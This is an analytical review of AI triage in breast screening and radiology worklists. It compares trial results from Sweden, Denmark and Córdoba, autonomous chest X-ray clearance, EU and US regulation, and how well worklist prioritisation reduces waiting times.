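Of the 244 cancers, 208 (85%) were in exams that still had two readers. For these exams, the software gave the radiologists a warning and a set of marks without removing a reader. The highest-scoring 1% of exams contained 136 cancers. Most of the gain probably came from these high-scoring exams, and a programme could probably have had much of it while keeping two readers for every exam.

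Any cancers missed because of the routing would be among the exams with a single reader. MASAI did not measure how many more two readers would have found, because the software never scored the control group's exams. The Norwegian archive allows a rough estimate, though its radiologists used neither scores nor marks and the software was a different product. There, a lone reader would have missed between 19% and 44% of the screen-detected cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams. If that also held for scores 1 to 7 in Sweden, a second reader would have found one to five more cancers. For scores 8 and 9, the average miss rate of 11% would add about four. The total of five to nine is well below the 41 extra cancers found in the AI group at that point.

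By the same numbers, reading every exam with a score of 8 or 9 twice would have found about one more cancer per 1,700 extra reads. For scores 1 to 7, each additional cancer would have taken at least 6,000 extra reads. A second reader therefore seems most useful for scores 8 and 9, and a programme that wants to add back some of the reads MASAI saved should start there.

Two studies could separate the effects properly. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so researchers could reanalyse them with newer software. Scoring the control group's exams the same way would show whether double reading had found more cancers at the low end. A new trial could add a third group, in which two radiologists read every exam with the scores and marks. Comparing that group with the MASAI arrangement would isolate the effect of removing a reader.

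The gain may also depend on practice. Detection in the AI group was 20% higher than in the control group at the safety check and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software, and perhaps trusting it more as they saw the results of their recalls. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, but if they are right, results from a programme's first few months may understate the eventual gain.

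### Limits of the Swedish result

All the reading took place at one centre, with one manufacturer's X-ray machines and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read exams alone, which matters because the quality of a single read depends entirely on one person. The programme also recalls few women, about 2%, or roughly half the Norwegian rate. The result is good evidence for a similar Swedish clinic, but weaker evidence for a programme with several types of machine or many junior readers. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method.

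Every exam in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial provides no direct evidence about clearing exams without one.

Invasive lobular cancers went against the trend, with AI-supported reading finding 31 and double reading finding 40. These cancers can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to become interval cancers. The difference could be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23. Hernström and colleagues point out that a Spanish study also found relatively fewer lobular cancers with AI, although its numbers were small too. The software may give lobular cancers low scores, but an earlier study on stored exams did not support this explanation. More data would be worth collecting, because a large gain in common cancers could easily hide a loss in a rarer type.

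### The Danish programme before and after

In the Capital Region of Denmark, two radiologists used to read every exam independently. Since 18 November 2021, Transpara has acted as the first reader for low-risk exams and one experienced radiologist as the second. If they disagree, the exam goes to a consensus list, and radiologists always make the final decision. Two radiologists still read all other exams and can use the software's marks. The region first counted scores up to 5 as low risk, then raised the cut-off to 7 in May 2022. It therefore keeps two readers for exams scoring 8 or 9, which had one reader in the MASAI trial.

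In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the last year before the change with 58,246 screened in the first eleven months after it. The number of reads fell by 33.5%. Cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women screened, or 12 more cancers per 10,000 women. Recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. As in Sweden, the share of cancers that were in situ rose, from 15.1% to 20.4%.

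These women were not randomly assigned, so other changes could have contributed. The most obvious is that screening was running late. The median time since a woman's previous screening rose from 845 days before the change to 993 days after it, which gave tumours nearly five more months to grow. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the head of the programme, compares women with similar gaps between screenings. Among those last screened about 2.3 to 2.7 years earlier, the detection rate was 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it. The rate was also higher with AI among women with shorter and longer gaps, though those differences could be due to chance. The delay therefore probably does not explain the whole increase.

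The 20% fall in recalls looks less impressive when compared with earlier years. Vejborg gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the screening round from 2018 to 2020. The rate was unusually high in the year used for comparison, and with AI it returned to about its earlier level, so some of the reduction may have happened without AI.

The minimum follow-up in Lauritzen and colleagues' study was only about six months. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that two American radiologists, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, objected that this was too short to count missed cancers. They also warned that higher detection might not lead to fewer interval cancers.

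A later and larger analysis by Lauritzen, which appears to cover the same programme, does include interval cancers. It compares 156,151 women screened with AI with 114,823 screened before. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, reads fell by 36%, and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. This ratio is the share of all known cancers that were interval cancers, which equals 100% minus the sensitivity. It falls whenever screening detects more cancers, so the drop does not show that there were fewer interval cancers per woman, the reduction that MASAI could not prove.

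According to the published rates, screening before AI detected 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women with a sensitivity of 69.7%, which implies 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000. With AI, it detected 7.8 per 1,000 with a sensitivity of 73.3%, which again implies 2.8. Lee and Friedewald's warning therefore seems to have been right, because screening found more cancers but about as many women as before had a cancer diagnosed between screenings.

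This is still a good result for a programme that aimed to reduce reads. The rates imply roughly 325 interval cancers before the change and 440 after it, several times as many as in MASAI. If all the women had the same follow-up, the ratio of interval cancers per woman after the change to those before it is about 1.0, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.16. The upper limit would fall within MASAI's 20% margin, by slightly more than MASAI's own did. However, because the study compared periods before and after the change, a difference in the women or in the timing of screening could have hidden a small increase.

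### What the remaining reader found

In the Danish programme, the one remaining radiologist still found cancers in exams that the software had rated low-risk. There were 53,438 such exams by the end of 2022. Vejborg reports that the radiologists recalled 215 of the women, and 14 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 3,800 exams, a slightly higher rate than in MASAI's lowest-risk group. The count does not include cancers that the single reader missed.

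All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the women's previous exams. The radiologists could compare the new images with the old ones, but the software had only the new ones. A small spot that has looked the same for six years is probably harmless, but it may be worrying if it wasn't there two years ago. This suggests that the human reader was useful mainly because they had the older images. A second radiologist would have had the same older images as the first, so might have added less.

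The evidence so far is not encouraging for replacing the last reader with software that also has the earlier images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a test of another system on 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams, in which adding earlier exams did not significantly change the AUROC. But fourteen cancers among 53,438 low-risk exams could move above the cut-off and barely affect the AUROC, so the more important measure is how many cancers remain below the cut-off when the software has the earlier images.

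## Clearing low-risk images with no human reader

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in the Swedish trial and the Danish programme. The AITIC trial (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba) in Spain tested having no one look at the low-scoring mammograms. Its results came out in March 2026.

### The Córdoba trial

Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part, and each exam went through two processes in parallel. In the standard process, two radiologists read the exam without software. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored it first. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the software's help. The recall counts below are calculated from figures in the fullest account, an OncoDaily news report titled *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography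 and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Reads | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | About 1,500 (4.8%) | About 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The number of reads fell by 63.6%. The researchers had predicted a fall of more than 50%, according to the trial's registry entry, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*.

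Recalls rose by 14.8%, or about 220 more women, of whom about 190 did not have cancer. Allegretto's press report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes the recall rate as non-inferior, but the trial's abstract, reprinted in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), gives the opposite result. The non-inferiority margin allowed a relative rise of 5%, and the confidence interval ran from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above that limit.

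Nearly all the extra recalls and extra cancers detected came from the 17,333 women who had two-dimensional mammograms. Among the 13,968 who had tomosynthesis, reads fell by 65.5% while detection and recall stayed about the same.

### What a paired trial can measure

AITIC is a paired trial, which uses both methods on the same exams. Every woman still received the standard reading, so none depended on the software alone. This makes the trial a fairly safe way to test the risky practice of clearing images with no human reader.

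Pairing also makes a trial much more sensitive. Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, so those cases don't help show which strategy is better. The AI strategy alone found 54 and the standard reading alone found 24, a split that would be very unlikely if the two were equally good (p < 0.001). If the same totals, 228 for AI and 198 for standard reading, had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, the difference could easily have been chance (p of about 0.15), because one group might have included more women with cancer.

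The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard reading missed, but it also missed 24 that the standard reading found, so the net gain was 30. The software, Transpara, cleared 11 of those 24 and passed the other 13 exams to two radiologists, who did not recall the women. The developer's summary, ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), confusingly counts only the 11 that the software cleared as missed with Transpara and compares them to 54 missed without it, which suggests a net gain of 43.

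A paired trial cannot count cancers that both strategies miss until they are diagnosed, which can take years. In the Norwegian archive, the lowest-scoring 70% of exams had about 0.9 interval cancers per 1,000. At that rate, the 19,917 exams that the software cleared in Córdoba would have about 17. Longer follow-up could find these cancers, but they would count equally against both strategies. Because every woman had the benefit of both, follow-up could not show which strategy leads to fewer interval cancers; that comparison requires separate groups, as in MASAI.

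The design also slightly understates the share of cancers that the software cleared. Cancers in cleared exams could be found only by the standard readers, while the others had two chances of being found. The software cleared 11 of the 252 known cancers (4.4%), but a fairer figure is 11 of the 198 that standard reading found (5.6%). The corresponding figure in the Norwegian archive was 1.8%, with different software and a slightly larger share of exams cleared.

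### What the unread exams cost

The 30 extra cancers are a poor argument for leaving exams unread. Among the 11,384 exams that radiologists read in both processes, they found 228 cancers with the AI strategy and 187 with standard reading. Among the 19,917 cleared exams, they found 11 with standard reading and none with the AI strategy, because no one read those exams. Reading with AI support therefore added 41 cancers to the total, while clearing exams removed 11. Radiologists may have read better because they had fewer exams, but the trial could not test this.

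A programme could keep the AI support and still have someone read the low-scoring exams. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the missed cancers, which must mean 10 of the 11, were flagged by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader picked at random would therefore have found about six of them. The table shows the estimated results of each arrangement in Córdoba, assuming that radiologists read low-scoring exams as carefully as the standard readers did.

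| Readers for exams scoring 1–7 | Total reads | Reduction in reads | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22,768 | 63.6% | 228 |
| One | 42,685 | 31.8% | About 234 |
| Two | 62,602 | None | About 239 |

Having one radiologist read the low-risk exams, instead of none, would have found about one more cancer for every 3,300 reads. The exams scoring 8 to 10 had one cancer for every 100 reads. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

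Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, even though the software cleared fewer of these than two-dimensional exams. That is about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams, compared with one per 5,400 cleared two-dimensional exams. Eleven cancers is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and the UCLA researchers also found that Transpara put a larger share of cancers in the low-risk group on tomosynthesis. The detection rate for tomosynthesis in AITIC therefore stayed stable because gains elsewhere offset the loss of nine cancers. Based on these data, I would pick two-dimensional exams as the first candidate for clearing and keep human readers for tomosynthesis.

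### Normal chest X-rays

Software that clears chest X-rays reached the market earlier. Oxipit's ChestLink won EU clearance in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. The task is broader than in breast screening because a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, and the software has to rule out all of them before calling an image normal.

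*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that clears chest X-rays with no human reader. On average, the software cleared 42.3% of X-rays, with a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Four of the studies show how much results vary around those averages.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Sensitivity |
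| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 99.9% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 96.2% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 66.7% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 99.1% |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but its negative predictive value was still 99.9% because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. The Danish software missed very few but cleared only 130 X-rays. The review's 28% figure for Denmark is the share of normal X-rays cleared. The 42.3% that Vasilev and colleagues call a weighted average is the plain mean of the 12 datasets in their table. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%, because 98% of the images come from three huge studies, and a hospital can't use either number to predict its own result.

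The Moscow study has the most impressive figures, and it shares several authors with the review. Its strength is that it ran on a live stream of exams. But it reports no false alarms among more than half a million X-rays, and it counts 45% of them as abnormal, while the review's introduction puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. The study most likely counted every X-ray that the software flagged as an abnormal one. If only 10% were truly abnormal, the 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5%, and at 1% it would be 95%.

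The check on accuracy is also weaker than in breast screening. Most of these studies had no equivalent of a cancer registry, and the review gives radiologists' reports as the reference standard, so an abnormality that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would not count as a miss. Radiologists overlook a fair number of abnormalities; in the Danish study, the original hospital reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays.

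Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and only two of the 11 studies were prospective. They also suggest having two independent programs check each X-ray, which they expect to eliminate clinically significant errors. A second program would probably help, but if an abnormality is faint enough for one program to miss, the other is more likely than average to miss it too.

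### What the European Union allows

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE certificate for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate allows Vara to sell the software in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, explains that the certificate covers only organised population screening, and that at least one radiologist must read every exam the software does not classify as clearly normal. It excludes patients with symptoms, which makes sense because cancer is much more common among them, so the software would miss more of it.

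Certification for autonomous use doesn't match the published evidence. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its CE certificate nor its US clearance covers the autonomous use that AITIC tested. Vara has a certificate that covers such use, but in PRAIM, the large German study it cites in support, radiologists still read the exams labelled normal, and the researchers could only simulate leaving them unread. RT Medical, an imaging software company, notes that no peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated autonomous triage in live operation. The Norwegian archive study used Vara's software and is probably the best public guide to what it might miss.

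According to Vara (2026), the certificate depended on a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON tracks changes in X-ray equipment and daily performance at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. Vara also says its software can compare up to three rounds of earlier exams, which might help it catch changes like those the remaining Danish readers spotted.

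Vara also intends ATMON to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Vara interprets this as keeping a human "on the loop", supervising the system as a whole. That seems reasonable, since Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop such a system, but does not generally require them to check each result. However, nobody can override a particular result without looking at the exam, so oversight of cleared exams works only at the level of the site.

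A certificate does not oblige or even permit a screening programme to use the software this way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's binding national guideline, under which two radiologists read each exam. Vara acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet allow autonomous triage. Researchers in Denmark used more than 249,000 stored mammograms to simulate software that cleared low-risk exams and recalled high-risk women by itself. Reads fell by 49.7% and detection rose slightly. But one of the researchers, Mohammad Talal Elhakim, says in RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* that national guidelines prohibit fully replacing radiologists.

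### What the United States allows

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never cleared software to report mammograms on its own, according to RT Medical. American radiologists have opposed the idea for years. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that in 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on creating an approval route for autonomous software. They argued that such programs often perform poorly on varied groups of patients, and that no good criteria existed for showing that a program would work across hospitals.

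In October 2025, a petition asked the FDA to exempt some AI software that works alongside radiologists from review before sale, partly on the grounds that radiologists would readily notice if a change made it less safe or effective. The FDA rejected that argument in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The Radiological Society of North America warned in its comments on the petition that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", showing up as missed findings or delayed diagnoses. If radiologists cannot be relied on to notice the software's errors in images they read, those errors are even more likely to go unnoticed in images no radiologist sees.

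The FDA has been more open to software that drafts radiology reports. It has given breakthrough designation to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*), and a third company, Harrison.ai, announced the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell the product. A radiologist still reviews the drafts from the two programs Palmer describes.

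### Should anyone clear an image that nobody has seen?

The main argument for clearing low-risk images without a human reader is that radiologists' time is scarce and low-scoring exams are a poor use of it. In Córdoba, the standard readers did 39,834 reads of the exams that the software cleared and found 11 cancers. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds a read, that is about 450 hours. However, the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women, and at an hour each, those recalls would take up nearly half of the time saved. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, so the actual saving was probably larger.

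Supporters also point out that human readers miss cancers, and the AITIC researchers argue, according to ScreenPoint Medical's summary, that radiologists miss more without AI support. That was true in their trial, but a programme could use AI support and still have one reader check low-scoring exams. Some programmes could reasonably accept missing the six or so cancers that this reader would have found in Córdoba, especially if the alternative is a long delay in screening.

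Counting cancers does not capture everything a radiologist does. A radiologist may notice that an image is blurred or missing part of the breast, while the software might give the same exam a low risk score. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers therefore want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring before any programme adopts their strategy.

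A single software fault can also affect more exams than one person's errors. A radiologist's bad week affects only the exams that person reads, and a second reader may catch some of the mistakes, but a faulty software update could affect every site that installs it. Vara is used for more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, according to MedTech Dive, so even a small drop in sensitivity could matter if all those sites used autonomous triage. ATMON should catch a sudden change in the scores, but a cancer in a cleared exam may not be found for a year or two.

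Without the standard readers, the 11 women in Córdoba whose cancers the software missed would have received normal results that no person had checked. It is unclear who would be responsible for such a miss. RT Medical points out that in most countries a radiology report is a medical act tied to a licensed physician, and that certifying the device does not settle who is liable when no physician is involved.

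## Moving urgent scans up the reading list

Triage software can also leave every exam with its usual reader and change only the reading order. Radiologists call this worklist prioritisation because it reorders the worklist, their on-screen list of unread exams. Hospitals use it mainly for emergencies such as bleeding in the brain, a blood clot in the lungs or a collapsed lung. Without it, many departments read exams in order of arrival, except those the referring doctor has marked urgent.

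### Flagging a scan and moving it

Software that detects a possible bleed can open a pop-up beside the worklist, mark the scan in the list, or move the scan to the top. The pop-up and the mark change the reading order only if the radiologist acts on them.

O'Neill and colleagues tried all three on head CTs at a busy academic practice between September 2017 and March 2019. Neither the pop-up nor the mark changed how long scans waited. When the practice started reordering the list according to the flags, flagged scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unflagged scans 15.5, after adjusting for queue length. The difference was largest for scans ordered as routine, which had been at the back of the queue and could move up the furthest. The study prompted a commentary by Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*

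The three-and-a-half-minute gap is small, and it slightly overstates the benefit because O'Neill and colleagues compared flagged scans with unflagged ones, and moving some scans forward delays the rest.

### The arithmetic of a reordered queue

Suppose a radiologist starts a shift with 60 unread head CTs, 6 of which show a bleed, and takes 5 minutes to read each one. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the first scan has no wait, the last waits 295 minutes, and the average wait is 147.5 minutes. Now suppose software flags 10 scans, 5 of which show a bleed, and the radiologist reads those 10 first.

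| | Number of scans | Mean wait in order of arrival | Mean wait with flagged scans first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged scans | 10 | 147.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Unflagged scans | 50 | 147.5 minutes | 172.5 minutes |
| All scans | 60 | 147.5 minutes | 147.5 minutes |
| Scans with a bleed | 6 | 147.5 minutes | 47.5 minutes |

The average over all scans does not change because the radiologist works no faster. Ten scans gain 125 minutes each and fifty lose 25 minutes each, which is 1,250 minutes either way. In general, if the software flags *f* of *N* scans and each takes *t* minutes, then

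**time saved per flagged scan = *t*(*N* − *f*)/2**

**time lost per unflagged scan = *tf*/2**

The trade is usually worthwhile, since a patient with a normal scan loses little by waiting another 25 minutes. But one of the patients who wait longer has a bleed that the software missed, and that patient's scan now goes unread for an average of 172.5 minutes.

*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) develops the same idea for a working department, where new scans keep arriving and radiologists read all the flagged ones before any of the others. Reading times matter too. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, estimated that trainee radiologists took about 12 minutes to read a chest CT showing a lung clot and about 6 minutes to read the average other exam in their queue. If flagged scans take twice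 as long to read as the others, moving them up the list adds twice as much total waiting time for the unflagged scans as it saves for the flagged ones.

A hospital could try to catch the sixth bleed by lowering the cut-off so that the software flags more scans. If it took 30 flags to include all six, the average wait for a bleed would be 72.5 minutes, longer than when the software missed one. The two averages are equal at 20 flags. A hospital might still accept more than 20, because the patient whose bleed was missed would gain a great deal even if the other five waited longer.

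### Missed cases and maximum-wait rules

In the example, the scan with the missed bleed waits only 25 minutes longer because no new scans arrive. In a live queue, newly flagged scans would keep going ahead of it. *Advanced machine learning in action* describes an early case from 2017, in which software upgraded 94 of 347 routine head CTs to urgent. Sixty of the 94 had a bleed. The median time to interpretation was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for routine ones. But the software's sensitivity was only 70%, which implies that roughly two dozen scans with bleeds stayed in the routine queue.

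A maximum-wait rule limits this damage by moving any exam to the front once it has waited longer than a set time. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, tested such a rule in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, based on the workload of a German university hospital. The software looked for eight findings and sorted the X-rays by urgency, with collapsed lung first. The table gives the minutes from X-ray to report.

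| | Order of arrival | Sorted by software | Sorted, with a maximum wait | Sorted by perfect software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, mean | 80 | 36 | 39 | 30 |
| Collapsed lung, longest | 890 | 1,178 | 979 | 320 |
| Congestion, mean | 81 | 45 | 48 | 35 |
| Congestion, longest | 916 | 2,018 | 1,357 | 510 |
| Normal X-ray, mean | 80 | 114 | 114 | 132 |

The rule lengthened the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung by about 3 minutes and shortened their longest wait by more than 3 hours. The longest waits were still longer than when scans were read in order of arrival, by about an hour and a half for collapsed lung and more than seven hours for congestion (fluid backing up in the lungs). Baltruschat and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the rule solves the problem of missed cases. Each longest wait is a single case among tens of thousands, so it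 could easily differ in another run.

A more sensitive setting did not speed up reporting. Baltruschat and colleagues lowered the cut-off until the software missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%, which raised its false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The mean time to report rose by a minute, and the longest rose to 1,293 minutes.

A sensible starting point for the time limit is how long a patient with an undetected emergency can safely wait, although a department without enough radiologists may be unable to keep to it. If the limit is very short, most exams will reach it and the queue will return to roughly the order of arrival, while a very long limit will leave a missed case waiting almost as long as it would without the rule.

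Patients can also have an emergency that no triage program is designed to detect. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a department that runs several triage programs at once. Patients with the targeted conditions can wait less, while those with other urgent conditions can wait longer. A study that measures only the targeted patients will not show this delay, so hospitals should track waiting times for all urgent diagnoses.

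### Why a short queue leaves nothing to gain

If a radiologist has three scans waiting and the software flags one, the formula gives a saving of 5 minutes. If the radiologist is free when the scan arrives, the saving is zero.

Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, saw this pattern at the University of Chicago. They compared 4,694 CT scans for suspected lung clots taken before the hospital installed triage software with 6,558 taken afterwards. During working hours, the mean time to a first report on scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it barely changed, going from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes.

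How often exams arrive probably explains much of the difference. A new exam of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Each took about 6.2 minutes to read on average, so three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 65% otherwise. Queues grow quickly as staff get close to being busy all the time, so a flagged scan had many more scans to overtake during working hours. When Thompson and colleagues put these figures into a queueing model, it predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes otherwise, close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8.

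In the same model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduces the software's benefit to almost nothing. It would also shorten the wait for everyone, including patients whose clots the software missed. If a hospital can find a fourth radiologist, hiring one is the better way to cut waiting times.

The Chicago evidence has weaknesses. The department usually had three or four radiologists on site, and the model matches the working-hours result only if three were there. By the usual approximation, the difference between the two observed savings could be due to chance (p of about 0.08). Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the recorded completion time was later than the report. The period with the software also fell largely within the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients may have been different.

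Queue length could still explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies of lung clots. Thompson and colleagues cite three studies of scans ordered for a suspected clot, which doctors already treat as fairly urgent. These studies found mean savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes, and only the last was statistically significant. Topff and colleagues studied clots found by chance on scans taken for other reasons, which can wait in a queue for days. The median time to report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. However, Savage and colleagues also studied chance findings and found no significant change, so a long potential wait does not guarantee a gain.

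*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that radiologists opened flagged head CTs sooner when the patient was an outpatient or already admitted. For emergency patients, the reduction in waiting time was not statistically significant.

### Conflicting results from hospitals

The largest disagreements are between studies that changed different things. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* both cover the Alabama study below. The Korean results come from *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025), and the Singapore results come from *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan,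 Png and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Design | What the software did | Without software | With software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial, 2020 | 620 head CTs, with flags switched off at random for half of the positive scans | Marked scans in the worklist | 132 minutes to report | 73 minutes |
| Alabama | 9,954 head CTs, before and after | Opened a pop-up outside the worklist | 147.1 minutes to report a bleed | 149.9 minutes |
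| Korea | 956 head CTs, before and after | Showed a score in the worklist | Median place of a bleed in the day's reading: 7.25 | 1.5 |
| Singapore | 1,054 chest X-rays, which the same radiologists read twice | Reordered the worklist and drafted reports | 876 minutes to report | 82 minutes |

The randomised trial has the best design of the four, but it was small. The software rated only 122 scans positive, 105 of them correctly, and reporting times varied widely. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction, and found p < 0.05. If the two groups were equal in size, the more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and the true saving could be anywhere from nothing to about two hours. Unflagged scans also shared a queue with flagged ones, so the flagging may have slightly delayed the comparison group.

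The Alabama result is closer to O'Neill's than it looks, because a pop-up had no effect in either study. It is good evidence against a pop-up outside the worklist but much weaker evidence against moving scans up the list. The software did not make radiologists more accurate either (99.5% without it, 99.2% with it), but they had little room to improve. Aidoc, the manufacturer, objected that doctors often pass on urgent findings by word of mouth before the report is final. This is a fair criticism of any study that measures the time to a final report, including those that favor the software.

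In Korea, radiologists saw a score from 0 to 100 for each scan and chose what to read next. The correlation between the order of arrival and the order of reading fell from 0.61 to 0.01, so they used the scores, but their accuracy did not change. O'Neill's mark in the worklist had no such effect on reading order, which suggests that a mark works only when radiologists choose to follow it. A hospital can easily check whether its radiologists do so by comparing the order of arrival with the order of reading in its own records.

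Even with an earlier place in the list, the average Korean scan with a bleed took 870 minutes to get a final report, down from 1,452. Reports on scans without a bleed also got faster, from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes, and reordering cannot speed up both groups. The smaller number of scans in the second period (415 against 541) may be part of the reason. The published averages for the first period are also inconsistent with each other, so the change in reading order is a more reliable result than the change in report times.

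The Singapore study shows the largest saving, but most of it cannot have come from reordering. The software also drafted the reports, and the median time a radiologist spent on an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The time for normal X-rays fell from 826 minutes to 88, although reordering should make them wait longer. In the sessions with software, critical X-rays took 42 minutes on average, compared with 82 for all X-rays, so reordering may have saved them about 40 minutes. Sridharan and colleagues measured time from the start of a reading session and warn that this is not the same as a patient's wait.

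### LungIMPACT and the wait after the report

The largest randomised test of worklist prioritisation is the British LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five National Health Service trusts in England. Each site used prioritisation on randomly chosen days. Radiologists and specially trained radiographers could see the software's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of prioritisation.

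| Median time from chest X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancers were also at a similar stage at diagnosis in the two groups. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not include prioritisation when they introduce chest X-ray software for this purpose.

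That conclusion seems right, although the trial could not have detected a small benefit. The X-ray report came 13 hours sooner, but diagnosis took about 46 days, so even the full gain would have brought diagnosis forward by only half a day. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-day difference. They hoped a faster report would lead to faster appointments, but it did not. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, lead researcher Woznitza says the bottleneck is everything that happens after reporting.

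The 13 hours may also be an overestimate. Because the typical wait was about two days, X-rays from days with prioritisation probably shared a queue with X-rays from days without it. A flagged X-ray from Tuesday could then overtake an unflagged one from Monday, which would lengthen waits in the group without prioritisation.

The trial's counts do hint at an effect. About 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days when prioritisation was on, compared with 3.0% when it was off. By a simple calculation, this difference is larger than chance would normally produce, but that calculation ignores that the trial randomised days, not patients. The main analysis would not show a rise in the number of early scans because it compares waiting times only among people who had a CT. Whatever the reason for the rise, it did not lead to clearly faster diagnosis.

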